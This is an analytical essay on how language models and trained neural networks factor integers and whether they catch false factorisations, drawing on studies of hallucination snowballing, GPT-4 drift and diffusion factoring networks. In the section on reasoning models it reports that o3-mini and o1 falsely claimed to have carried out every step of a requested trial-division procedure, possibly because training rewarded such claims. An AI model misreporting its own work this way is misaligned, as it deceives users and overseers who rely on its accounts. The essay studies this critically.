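A model can also do well by using a number's special form. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, as an estimate of where the primes lie. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied groups of neighbouring primes until the product matched, which gave the correct answer.

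This method works because the six primes are consecutive. Primes of this size are about 12 apart on average, so six in a row must all lie near the sixth root. Fermat's method starts at the square root for the same reason. The interval contains 35 odd numbers, of which seven are prime: 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177, 200,183 and 200,191. That leaves two possible runs of six. The first six average 200,162.3, the same as the sixth root, so they are the answer. Trial division from 2 upwards would have had to test about 18,000 primes before reaching the first factor.

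Ren and colleagues nevertheless count this as "solution hacking", their term for a correct answer reached by a shortcut that bypasses the ability a question is meant to test. They ask whether the shortcut replaces the central step, whether it avoids the intended kind of reasoning, and whether the solution fails to establish the answer independently. They think all three apply here. The model replaced a derivation from number theory with a numerical search and confirmed only that its candidates matched the given product.

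The last of these objections is wrong for this problem. A number has only one prime factorisation, so if six primes multiply to it, they are its prime factors and no other answer needs to be ruled out. Using the sixth root to narrow the search to a small interval is also mathematical reasoning. Ren and colleagues themselves accept testing candidates when it is a recognised method and the check is conclusive. Factoring methods, from trial division to the sieves, generally work by searching for candidates and then checking them.

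Their other two objections depend on what the question was for. If whoever wrote it wanted to see an argument from number theory, we cannot tell from the final answer whether the model could have produced one. The boundary is hard to draw even for specialists with written guidelines. Ren and colleagues had one expert label each solution in their sample, and their automatic judge agreed with those labels about 75 per cent of the time overall and 80 per cent in mathematics.

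The six-primes solution should count as a success at factoring, though only for numbers of a special form. The same approach would make little progress on an ordinary semiprime. For example, the square root of 178,097 is about 422, but its factors, 313 and 569, are both more than 100 away from that root.

The classification affects how people test models. Ren and colleagues gave models a set of hard mathematics problems with an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. The models, which had previously answered every question, declined 27.3 per cent of them, and accuracy fell from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent. Such an instruction may suit a test of proofs, but in a factoring test it would discourage the search that the task requires.

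## Do models recognise their own false factorisations?

The small DeepSeek model arrived at a false factorisation of 177,750 by rechecking its own work. A model might do better if someone asked it about its answer in a new, separate question. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, in the same study in which GPT-4 factorised 9,677 as 13 × 745.

### Asking the same model twice

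The researchers picked 500 primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked each model whether each number was prime. The right answer was always yes, so a model that answered no could only support its answer with false factors. The models always offered some justification. The researchers used ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) to extract the proposed factors from these replies, and found no mistakes in the 30 extractions they checked by hand.

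GPT-4 had claimed that 9,791 equals 13 × 751. In a new session, the researchers asked it separately whether 9,791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 answered no both times.

ChatGPT wrongly called 339 of the 500 primes composite, and GPT-4 did so for 374. GPT-4 later rejected 346 of its 374 false factorisations (92.5 per cent), while ChatGPT rejected 125 of its 339 (36.9 per cent).

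The study's best-known figures, 67 per cent of errors recognised by ChatGPT and 87 per cent by GPT-4, are averages over three tasks. ChatGPT's average is higher than its figure for false factorisations, while GPT-4's is lower. In the other two tasks, the models had to say whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT recognised 96.6 per cent of its errors about flights, where the question included the list of real flights. This raised its average and obscured its failure to recognise most of its false factorisations.

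The other two factorisations in the paper are also wrong in the last digit, as with 13 × 745. The product 3 × 3,577 ends in 1, but 10,733 ends in 3, and 13 × 751 ends in 3, but 9,791 ends in 1. All three products are within 0.3 per cent of the number to be factorised, so GPT-4 had found factors of about the right size. It could certainly multiply 3 by 7, which is all it takes to reject 3 × 3,577, so in these cases GPT-4 was able to check its answers but failed to do so.

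### Committing to an answer

Zhang and colleagues trace the false factors to the first word of the reply. Across the three tasks, GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 98.40 per cent. The model therefore had to choose its answer in a single forward pass, which is probably too little computation to test whether a long number is prime, though no theorem rules it out for four-digit numbers. The model then predicts the rest of the reply from text that includes that answer. If it has answered "No" when asked whether 9,677 is prime, the natural continuation is to give factors, so it produces false ones.

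The researchers call this "hallucination snowballing". A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model, and it snowballs when the model supports it with further false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. The 2024 version of the study suggests that training text makes this worse because writers correct their mistakes before they publish, so that text contains few examples of someone noticing a mistake and changing course.

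This explains the invented factors better than it explains the confident verdict before them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing, because a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. "No" is a good guess when the question is whether a number is prime, since about 89 per cent of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are composite, as are 72 per cent of those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A model that answered no without calculating would usually be right about random numbers, but it would be wrong about every number in this test, because they were all prime.

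If early commitment causes the errors, having the model reason before it answers should prevent them. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question, ChatGPT's errors fell from 339 to 2 and GPT-4's from 374 to 37. In separate sessions, GPT-4 rejected the false claims behind 35 of those 37. But with the same instruction, the number of primes that Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) got wrong rose from 248 to 367.

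The improvement also largely disappeared when one question covered three numbers. With the same instruction, ChatGPT got 42.8 per cent of these questions wrong and GPT-4 70.4 per cent. Having to judge three numbers instead of one doesn't explain error rates this high. If GPT-4 misjudged each number independently 7.4 per cent of the time, as it had with single numbers, it would get about 21 per cent of the three-number questions wrong, and ChatGPT only about 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues read the replies and found that the models were again answering too early. Some of the marking may be unreliable, because the sample question printed in the paper includes 2,171, which is not prime (it is 13 × 167).

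Beam search, here set to keep ten possible continuations, compares their overall probabilities, so it can still reject a reply that opens with the wrong verdict if another is more probable. With Llama 2, it cut the errors on primes from 248 to 176 but raised those on senators from 265 to 365.

### When every right answer is the same

Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered no would seem unable to recognise primes but able to recognise all its own mistakes. The table compares such a model with the real ones, which answered without the step-by-step instruction.

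| Model | Primes called composite | False factorisations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), spring 2023 | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| A model that always answers no | 100% | 100% |

The researchers reran the test in March 2024 and concluded that the new results still supported their findings. But a habit of answering no would produce almost exactly the same results. GPT-4's 2023 results are less extreme, since it called a quarter of the primes prime, but a weaker habit of answering no could still have inflated its score of 92.5 per cent. Such a habit can't explain ChatGPT's 2023 score, because ChatGPT accepted most of the false factors and so showed little ability to recognise them.

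A fair test needs follow-up questions whose correct answer is yes. If GPT-4 denies that 13 divides 9,677 but confirms that 89 divides 8,633, it is distinguishing divisors from non-divisors. Zhang and colleagues used only primes because every wrong verdict then comes with a false claim that is easy to identify. They could have kept that advantage and added true divisors of other numbers as controls.

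The step-by-step results have the same weakness, with the bias reversed. A model that lists some possible divisors, says that none divides the number and concludes that the number is prime would be right every time on a set of primes. Errors might have fallen from 374 to 37 because GPT-4 had started dividing, or only because writing steps had changed its usual guess from "composite" to "prime".

Answering the follow-up questions was also easier than judging a whole answer. "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" supplies the divisor and takes one division to answer. A model given the full reply, which includes a confident verdict, first has to notice that the factorisation is the claim to test. Rejecting 13 × 745 also doesn't establish that 9,677 is prime. To do that by trial division, the model would have to rule out all 25 primes up to 97. GPT-4 could therefore recognise that its factorisation was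 false without knowing that it was wrong to call 9,677 composite.

### Did GPT-4 get worse at recognising primes?

A test on the same 500 primes caused a public dispute in the summer of 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, asking them to think step by step and then answer yes or no to whether each number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 identified 97.6 per cent of the primes in March and only 2.4 per cent in June. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI's best model had deteriorated.

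Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the test contained no composite numbers. They added 500 in the same range as the original numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that none could be identified as composite from its last digit. On these numbers, the ranking reversed. The March version of GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

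In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own and still found a large drop, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The table shows their results separately for the two kinds of number and includes two simple rules for comparison.

| Model or rule | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
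| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | 67% | 84% |

The last row suggests why the two analyses disagree. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 per cent of these are even or end in 5. Someone who called a number composite only when it was even or ended in 5 would score 84 per cent on their test, the same as GPT-4 in March, but 50 per cent on a test with Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. The printed replies also fit this rule, though the matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used it. GPT-4 correctly ruled out 16,450 as a prime because it is even and 9,175 because it is a multiple of 5, but wrote that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder, although 4,323 is 3 × 1,441.

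GPT-4 probably lost the habit of examining the number before answering between March and June. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". The June version answered immediately, despite the instruction to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. The June scores show that the behaviour changed, but leave open whether the capability was still there.

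The two teams also disagree about what counts as checking. For the prime 19,997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the 33 odd primes up to 139, wrote that none of them divides the number, and concluded that it is prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to run the test, because it never divided by anything on the list. They would accept a written remainder for each prime as clear evidence that the model did the divisions, but they consider a bare "not divisible" for each one a grey area.

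Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this reply shows no divisions, and it would have looked the same if one of the 33 primes had divided the number. GPT-3.5's June reply about 17,077 has a more obvious gap. It tested the six primes up to 13, then stated that it had checked every prime up to the square root (about 130.7), of which there are 31. It correctly answered that 17,077 is prime.

GPT-3.5's March reply to the same question began with "[No]", then explained that no number up to 130.7 divides 17,077 and concluded that 17,077 is prime. The reply contradicted its wrong first word, which was the word the marking counted, and did not include an invented factor. Early commitment therefore makes a false factorisation more likely but doesn't always produce one.

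### Reasoning models

Reasoning models no longer have to settle the question in the first word of the visible reply, and they do far better on short questions of this kind. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave six models 100 questions on primes, divisibility, common factors and simple algebra. DeepSeek R1 got 97 per cent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 90 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the older Claude 3 Haiku. These scores combine all the question types, and the models gave only final answers, so there were no proposed factors to check.

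A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often reasoning models state false factorisations or catch them before finishing an answer. The search for six consecutive primes that Ren and colleagues describe included a multiplication that would have exposed a false factorisation. But in another case, the DeepSeek model never multiplied out its final list.

Reasoning models can also miss factors that exist. Halstead and Westover, in an undated post, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a short trial-division program and asked it to carry out every step by hand on 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. The model almost always found no factors and called the number prime. The program tries every whole number, so it needs 1,860 divisions to reach 1,861. Trying only primes would take 284 divisions, or roughly 5,700 tokens at 20 tokens per division, well within what a reasoning model can write.

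The prompt also asked the model to say whether it had skipped any steps. O3-mini often said it had not, even when the published summary of its reasoning showed it had noticed the omission. Halstead and Westover then ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on two other OpenAI models. In their table, o1 falsely claimed to have followed the program in 123 of 150 runs, and the earlier o1-preview did so in 61 of about 150, but their text gives much lower rates of 27 and 6.7 per cent. Some of the prompts hinted that the number was prime, but o1 also made the false claim in all 30 runs of one version that contained no hint.

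They suggest that the system scoring the models' replies during training had access to the final answer but not the chain of thought, so a model could score better by claiming to have used the requested method than by admitting that it hadn't. They also consider that the models may have treated such a tedious request as not meant literally. On either explanation, it is better to test whether 1,861 divides 6,340,427 than to ask a model whether it has checked its work.

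*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 more recent models on errors they had not made themselves. It used 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, with either a true or a false statement added to each. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell furthest, from 61.6 to 44.7 per cent. The models seldom identified the false statement, corrected it and then reached the right answer. Within several model families, the larger versions made such corrections more often but also lost more accuracy.

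The researchers compared false statements with true ones, so part of that loss may come from missing the help that a true statement gave. GPT-5.2's replies also averaged only about 45 tokens, so it wrote out almost no working in which to catch an error. A false factorisation should be easier to catch than a false claim about chemistry, because the model can refute it with one multiplication and no outside knowledge. No one has measured whether current reasoning models do that multiplication without being asked.

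## What does a neural network learn when it is trained only to factor?

A chatbot that factors a number may be following a method described in its training text. A network trained only on numbers and their factors has no such descriptions, so it must have developed any method it uses during training. In November 2026, O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment of this kind, using networks of up to 12 billion parameters. They report in the summary that the networks factored 68-bit numbers, but this claim rests on a single number, and the results for much shorter numbers are more informative.

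### Restoring hidden bits

The network works on one row of bits, which holds the semiprime, then the larger factor, then the smaller one. For 8,633, the row would be 10000110111001, then 1100001 (97), then 1011001 (89). During training, a program hides a run of neighbouring bits in each factor, from one bit to all of them, and the network predicts the hidden bits. The program also replaces some of the factor bits with the network's own earlier predictions, which may be wrong, so the network is also trained to correct mistakes.

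Researchers call this approach discrete diffusion. Diffusion models, best known as image generators, start from noise and remove it over many passes. Here the noise consists of hidden or wrong bits.

To factor a new number, the software starts with every factor bit hidden. The network gives each bit a probability of being 1, and the software draws a complete pair of factors from these probabilities. It then hides a new block of consecutive bits at a random place in each factor and runs the network again, feeding in the previous probabilities. Over successive passes, the hidden blocks shrink from almost the whole factor to a single bit. Extra passes help because a bit that was wrong early on can change once the bits around it have settled. The software never multiplies the two factors during this process to check them.

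The table gives the share of 1,024 test numbers that the networks factored, with one attempt at each number.

| Factor bits | Network size (parameters) | 1,024 passes | 4,096 passes | 16,384 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 325 million | 64.55% | 76.47% | 87.60% |
| 20 | 325 million | 1.86% | 4.59% | 8.30% |
| 34 | 12 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 15 factor bits, the network factors most numbers exactly, giving one pair of factors without checking it. Trial division still takes far less computation. Dividing by every odd number below 2^15 takes at most 16,384 divisions and never fails, whereas each of the network's 16,384 passes takes tens of billions of arithmetic operations.

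As the factors grew from 15 to 18 bits, each added bit roughly doubled the training steps needed to reach the same error. If that trend continued, 34-bit factors would need about half a million times as much training as 15-bit factors, and a 2,048-bit RSA number about 10^304 times as much.

The error on individual bits can be misleading, though. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated that a network with no ability to factor could still get about 73 per cent of the factor bits right. On average a third of the bits are visible, so it could copy those. The last bit of each factor is always 1. Where the hidden runs in the two factors don't line up, arithmetic fills some of the gaps. For example, the last three bits of the product and of one factor determine the last three bits of the other. The network could guess the remaining bits.

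In one set of short training runs, the error of networks for 24 or more factor bits levelled off at about that figure. In the main experiments, no network solved any test numbers until its error fell below this baseline. The small multiplication network that Bai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way similarly got most digits right but hardly any whole answers.

### Searching from the leading bits

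O'Donoghue and colleagues also combined the network with beam search, which chooses bits one at a time and keeps a limited number of the most probable partial answers. The search starts with the leading bit of each factor, alternates between the two factors, and discards any partial answer that can no longer give the right product. For example, if the factors of 8,633 are written in 7 bits, both must begin with 1, because a factor beginning with 0 would be at most 63 and the other at most 127, giving a product of at most 8,001. They can't both begin with 11, because each would then be at least 96 and the product at least 9,216.

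Size tests like these determine the first few bits and then rule out less and less, so the network has to rank the remaining candidates. The published results for beam search come from lightly trained networks. At 16 factor bits, one of them solved about 15.5 per cent of the test numbers when the search kept up to 1,024 partial answers. At 28 factor bits, the search solved none.

The search doesn't have to reach the last bit. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that anyone who knows the leading half of one factor's bits can find the rest in polynomial time. The idea is easiest to see on a small number. Suppose that someone knows the first four bits of 89, which are 1011. The factor is then 88 + x, where x is a whole number from 0 to 7. The unknown factor divides both 88 + x and 8,633, so it also divides

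$$(88 + x)(x - 98) + 8{,}633 = x^2 - 10x + 9.$$

For x from 0 to 7, the right-hand side lies between −16 and 9. The factor is at least 88, so its only multiple in that range is 0. So x² − 10x + 9 = 0, which gives x = 1 or x = 9. Only 1 is between 0 and 7, so the factor is 89.

The multiplier x − 98 was chosen to make the numbers on the right small. For long factors, finding a suitable combination is the hard part, and Coppersmith's method does it with LLL, an algorithm that finds short vectors in a grid of points.

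Coppersmith's method makes the network unnecessary at the shorter lengths. With 16-bit factors, it needs the first nine bits of one factor. At most 1,023 combinations of the two factors' first nine bits are compatible with the size of the product, so a search with room for 1,024 partial answers can keep them all. Applying Coppersmith's method to each would factor a balanced semiprime of this length.

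### One success in 15,523

For the 68-bit test, O'Donoghue and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter network on about 1.8 billion examples with 34 factor bits. They ran it for 500 passes on each test number, without beam search, and took one pair of proposed factors. They then applied Coppersmith's method to both proposals. The method succeeds if either proposal has its first 18 bits right. Of 15,523 numbers exactly 68 bits long, this procedure factored one: 182,990,651,592,147,505,079 = 15,850,613,929 × 11,544,704,351.

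Blind guessing would sometimes do as well. The first bit of a 34-bit factor is always 1, so its first 18 bits can take 131,072 values. Two guesses for each of 15,523 numbers would produce 0.24 successes on average.

A fairer baseline also uses the size of the semiprime. For 8,633, the larger factor must lie between the square root, about 93, and 127, the largest 7-bit number. The baseline picks a random number in that range, such as 105, and divides 8,633 by it to get 82, ignoring the remainder. Although this procedure never looks for a divisor, both numbers share their first three bits with the true factors, 97 and 89. In binary, 105 and 97 begin with 110, and 82 and 89 begin with 101. On the 68-bit numbers, this baseline would succeed 0.62 times on average, and at least once in about 46 per cent of such experiments.

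| Correct leading bits in at least one factor | Network | Blind guessing (expected) | Size-only baseline (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 701 | 242 | 609 |
| 10 or more | 189 | 61 | 152 |
| 12 or more | 49 | 15 | 37 |
| 14 or more | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| 18 or more | 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The network matched leading bits about three times as often as blind guessing, and size explains most of that advantage. After the fourth bit, the number of matches roughly halves with each further bit, as it would if the network guessed each one at random.

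The network beats the size-only baseline by about a quarter at ten bits, but it could do so without having learned anything about the later bits. The baseline gets its second number by division, so its two numbers tend to be right or wrong together. Two numbers that are less closely linked give something nearer to two separate chances of being right. In the one successful case, the network's numbers were only loosely linked. One had its first 19 bits right and the other only its first eight, so their product was more than 0.1 per cent too large. Dividing the semiprime by the better number would have given a much more accurate value for the other.

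The paper's summary describes the result as "successfully factoring 68-bit integers", up from the previous 56 bits. The body more cautiously attributes the success to chance, helped by an estimate of the factors' size. At 68 bits, the paper shows the network doing little more than estimating that size.

### Earlier networks

The 56-bit record comes from Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš (2023), in *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization*. Their network had only 5.8 million parameters. It also restored bits over many passes, but their software multiplied the proposed factors after every pass and stopped if the product was right. A number therefore counted as factored if any one of thousands of proposals was correct. The network factored 98 per cent of 32-bit numbers within 8,192 passes and 31 per cent of 40-bit numbers within 16,384. The researchers stopped at 56 bits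 because it was roughly the longest length at which the network factored any numbers.

Random trial division, which picks random odd numbers of the right length and tests whether each divides the semiprime, would need about 64,000 picks to reach a 98 per cent success rate at 32 bits and about 97,000 to reach 31 per cent at 40 bits. The network needed about an eighth as many passes at 32 bits and a sixth as many at 40 bits, so its proposals were clearly better than random, but each one took far more computation than a division. Freivalds and colleagues note that a standard method factors a 56-bit number in about 0.03 seconds, while their network can take several minutes.

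The network's mistakes resemble GPT-4's false factorisations. For 3,776,028,761, which is 59,393 × 63,577, it gave 59,229 × 63,789. That product is only 0.06 per cent too large, and its last 15 binary digits are correct. But both proposed factors are multiples of 3 and the original number is not, so adding up its digits would have ruled them out. The network generally predicted the outer bits of each factor best and the middle ones worst.

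Freivalds and colleagues also cite a 2005 network by Jansen and Nakayama that factored 37 per cent of 20-bit numbers. The figure rose to 90 per cent when a program tried changing up to four bits of each answer. If each answer was a single ten-bit factor, the program had up to 386 candidates to try, more than twice as many as the 172 primes below 1,024. The program's search could therefore account for most of the higher figure.

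Other researchers changed what the network had to produce. *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer* (2023) describes a network trained on the binary digits of a million 426-bit semiprimes to estimate the ratio between the factors, which Lawrence's extension of Fermat's method could then use. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe this approach's performance as unpromising. In *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2022) represented numbers as long vectors and used a network that gradually settles on a matching pair of factors. The network draws on stored vectors for the possible factors, and a complete set roughly doubles in size with each added factor bit.

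### Had the networks seen the primes before?

O'Donoghue and colleagues say that their training setup "rules out direct memorization", because no test number appeared in training. But the test numbers' prime factors did appear, as factors of other numbers. The table shows how often, assuming that all primes were equally common.

| Factor bits | Primes available | Possible products | Training examples per product | Appearances of each prime | Best accuracy |
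|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,512 | 6.2 million | 266 | 930,000 | 87.60% |
| 20 | 82,025 | 3.4 billion | 1.7 | 139,000 | 8.30% |
| 34 | 763 million | 2.9 × 10^17 | almost 0 | 5 | 0% |

At 15 factor bits, training covered almost every possible product many times, except about 2,000 that the researchers had set aside for testing. The network could not have memorised the test answers, so the researchers' claim is correct in the narrow sense. But it could have learned to recognise the multiples of each of 3,512 primes separately. That method would work on a new product of two primes from the training data but fail on a prime that was not in it.

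The growth in training suggests that something like this happened. When the factors grow from 15 to 16 bits, the number of primes grows by a factor of 1.9 and the number of products by 3.5. The training required roughly doubled, in line with the number of primes. O'Donoghue and colleagues note this match and say that the network benefited from having seen the same primes in other numbers.

Freivalds and colleagues ran the stricter test, keeping every prime in the test numbers out of the training factors. Their network still factored most 32-bit numbers, which shows that a network can learn something about factors that carries over to unfamiliar primes. But the software checked thousands of proposals for each number, so each proposal needed a much lower chance of being right than in DeepMind's experiment. Neither experiment shows that a network can reliably find unfamiliar prime factors in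 one unchecked answer.

Repetition is a more serious problem in *CALT* (Kera, Arakawa and Sato, 2025), which introduces software for training transformers on algebra. As a demonstration, Kera and colleagues trained a transformer to factor products of two to five different primes below 100, such as 108,606,433 = 13 × 37 × 43 × 59 × 89. It got 74.5 per cent of 1,000 test numbers completely right.

Only 68,380 such products exist, and the training set had 100,000 examples. Each example was equally likely to have two, three, four or five prime factors, so there were about 25,000 of each kind. That is enough to cover all 300 products of two primes, nearly all 2,300 products of three, about 86 per cent of the products of four and 38 per cent of the products of five. Unless the researchers removed duplicates, which the paper does not mention, about 81 per cent of the test numbers had already appeared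 in training, so a network that only recalled answers could have scored 74.5 per cent. The experiment shows that a transformer can map these numbers to their factors, but we can't tell from it whether any calculation was involved.

### A list of divisors

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, determined exactly what small transformers compute on a related problem, which is rarely possible for trained networks. He trained them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. Each transformer learned a list of divisors and output the largest one that divides both inputs, rather than learning Euclid's algorithm, which is fast even for very long numbers.

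For numbers written in base 10, the network learned only 13 of the first 100 possible answers: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. All are products of 2s and 5s, whose multiples are recognisable from their last digits. When the right answer was 15, the network gave 5, and when it was 7, the network gave 1. It still scored 84.7 per cent on random pairs because small divisors are by far the most common answers. Always answering 1 would score about 61 per cent. In base 60, a network learned 28 of the 100 answers and scored 95 per cent.

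Longer training and a better mix of examples extended the list, usually one small prime at a time and roughly in order. When a network learned a new prime, it also learned that prime's products with the numbers already on the list, so its score rose in sudden steps. Charton describes the process as a sieve and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. The best networks that followed this rule got 91 of the first 100 divisors right, including every prime up to 53. They would answer 1 for 776 and 8,633, the pair that revealed the factor 97 in the Pollard's rho example, because 97 was not on the list. When Charton made all answers equally common in training, some networks learned even more divisors, but their answers no longer followed a simple rule.

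Charton's networks learned a list even though a fast method exists for their problem, which is much easier than factoring. A network may fail to find a fast factoring method because none exists, but that failure is weak evidence that factoring is hard.

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) saw similar steps in a network trained to find the remainder when a large power is divided by a number up to 100. Accuracy for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped together from about 20 to 100 per cent, which suggests that the network had learned something about 23 that applied to all its multiples.

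Regularities in small divisors may also explain a result by Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*. They replaced each whole number with a symbol for the shape of its factorisation, so that 6, 10, 14 and 15 share a symbol. They then trained a transformer to predict missing symbols from the others, and it was right about 40 per cent of the time. Every fourth number is a multiple of 4, and the network gave low probability to sequences that break this pattern. However, it was not given the numbers themselves and did not produce any factors.

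A list of divisors can be enough to factor numbers if the list is complete. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a two-block transformer, with weights set by hand, that is meant to find the smallest prime factor of every number up to 99,999. It has one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316. Each neuron divides the input by its prime and switches on only if the result is a whole number. For 8,633, the neuron for 83 computes about 104.01 and stays off, while those for 89 and 97 switch on. A further step suppresses all but the neuron for the smallest prime, and the network outputs 89. If no neuron switches on, the number is prime and the network copies it to the output.

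For 15 factor bits, the same design would need 3,512 neurons, which is very few for a network with 325 million parameters. In principle, one pass could then do what DeepMind's network did 88 per cent of the time after 16,384 passes. For 34 factor bits, the design would need 763 million neurons. It depends on very precise arithmetic (64 bits per value), which may be part of why training does not produce it.

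### Good moves and lost games

Factoring can also be turned into a game, which lets a network learn from individual moves. *Searching for Primes* (Crasmaru, 2026) does this in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The player starts with tokens whose values are powers of two and add up to the number to be factored. The main move splits a token into two, each worth half as much. The player wins when the tokens can be arranged as the multiplication table of two binary numbers.

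For 143, the starting tokens are 64, 32, 32, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Splitting one 32 into two 16s, and then one of the 16s into two 8s, leaves 64, 32, 16, 8, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying each of 8, 2 and 1 by each of 8, 4 and 1 gives these same nine numbers, so the factors are 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 and 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

Crasmaru computed winning moves from known factors and trained networks to imitate those moves. The networks also received a hint, the number of 1s in each factor's binary form. With 16-bit factors, the best network chose the right move 95 per cent of the time but won only about 5 per cent of its games. An average game takes about 60 moves, and 0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. Most of the moves are routine, and the few decisive ones depend on the factors. With 12-bit factors, a network that was also given the winning position won every game, so it could execute the moves when it knew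 where to finish.

A tree search that tried 20,000 continuations before each move raised the result to two wins in five games with 16-bit factors. Five games are too few for a reliable rate, and the hint makes the numbers much easier to factor than they look. In the harder games that the search won, the hint leaves roughly 450 candidates for each factor, or about 200,000 possible pairs of primes. Testing every candidate for one factor would take at most a few hundred divisions, while the search tried more than a million continuations.

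The same network had a second output, which estimated whether the player could still win from a given position. It was right about 99 per cent of the time, whereas the network won unaided only 5 per cent of the time. The length of the games explains part of this difference, since a 1 per cent error rate can still lose a 60-move game. The choice of test positions probably explains more. Crasmaru made the lost positions by random changes, and many of those are presumably easier to recognise than a position reached from a winning one by a single plausible mistake.

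## Which procedures would produce the observed gap?

A model that fails to factor 8,633 but accepts 89 × 97 and rejects 89 × 107 could be working in at least four ways. It may recall a factorisation from its training text. It may rely on divisibility shortcuts, such as adding the digits to test for 3. It may carry out trial division and lose track or run out of space. Or it may guess two factors whose product is about the right size, then multiply them to check. All four can produce a gap between finding and checking, but they depend on different features of the number.

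### Numbers that separate the procedures

The table gives the expected effect on a model's accuracy when one feature of a semiprime changes.

| Procedure | Task | Longer number | Larger smallest factor | Closer factors | More familiar number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Finding | No direct effect | None | None | Much better |
| Recall | Checking | No direct effect | None | None | Better, after fewer sightings |
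| Divisibility shortcuts | Finding | Little effect | Fails beyond about 11 | None | None |
| Divisibility shortcuts | Checking | Little effect | None | None | None |
| Trial division | Finding | Slightly worse | Much worse | None | None |
| Trial division | Checking | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | None | None |
| Guess by size, then multiply | Finding | Worse | None | Much better | None |
| Guess by size, then multiply | Checking | Worse | Slightly worse | None | None |

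Only recall depends on how often people have written about a number. The number 2,047 is well known because it is the first number of the form 2ᵖ − 1, with p prime, that is not itself prime. The exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 give the primes 3, 7, 31 and 127, but 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89. For comparison, 1,909, which is 23 × 83, takes just as much searching to factor but has no similar reason to be well known.

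When the product's length is fixed, increasing the smaller factor also brings it closer to the larger one, so an experimenter can't vary its size and the closeness of the factors separately. Changing only the larger factor separates the two. Both 8,633 (89 × 97) and 887,597 (89 × 9,973) have 89 as their smaller factor, so trial division finds it at the twenty-fourth prime in both cases. Guessing primes downwards from the square root finds 89 on the first attempt for 8,633, but on the 137th for 887,597.

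| Number | Factors | Familiar? | Does an easy shortcut find a factor? | Primes tried, from 2 upwards | Primes tried, from the square root downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,633 | 89 × 97 | No | No | 24 | 1 |
| 8,637 | 3 × 2,879 | No | Yes, the digit sum | 2 | 23 |
| 2,047 | 23 × 89 | Yes | No | 9 | 6 |
| 1,909 | 23 × 83 | No | No | 9 | 6 |
| 887,597 | 89 × 9,973 | No | No | 24 | 137 |

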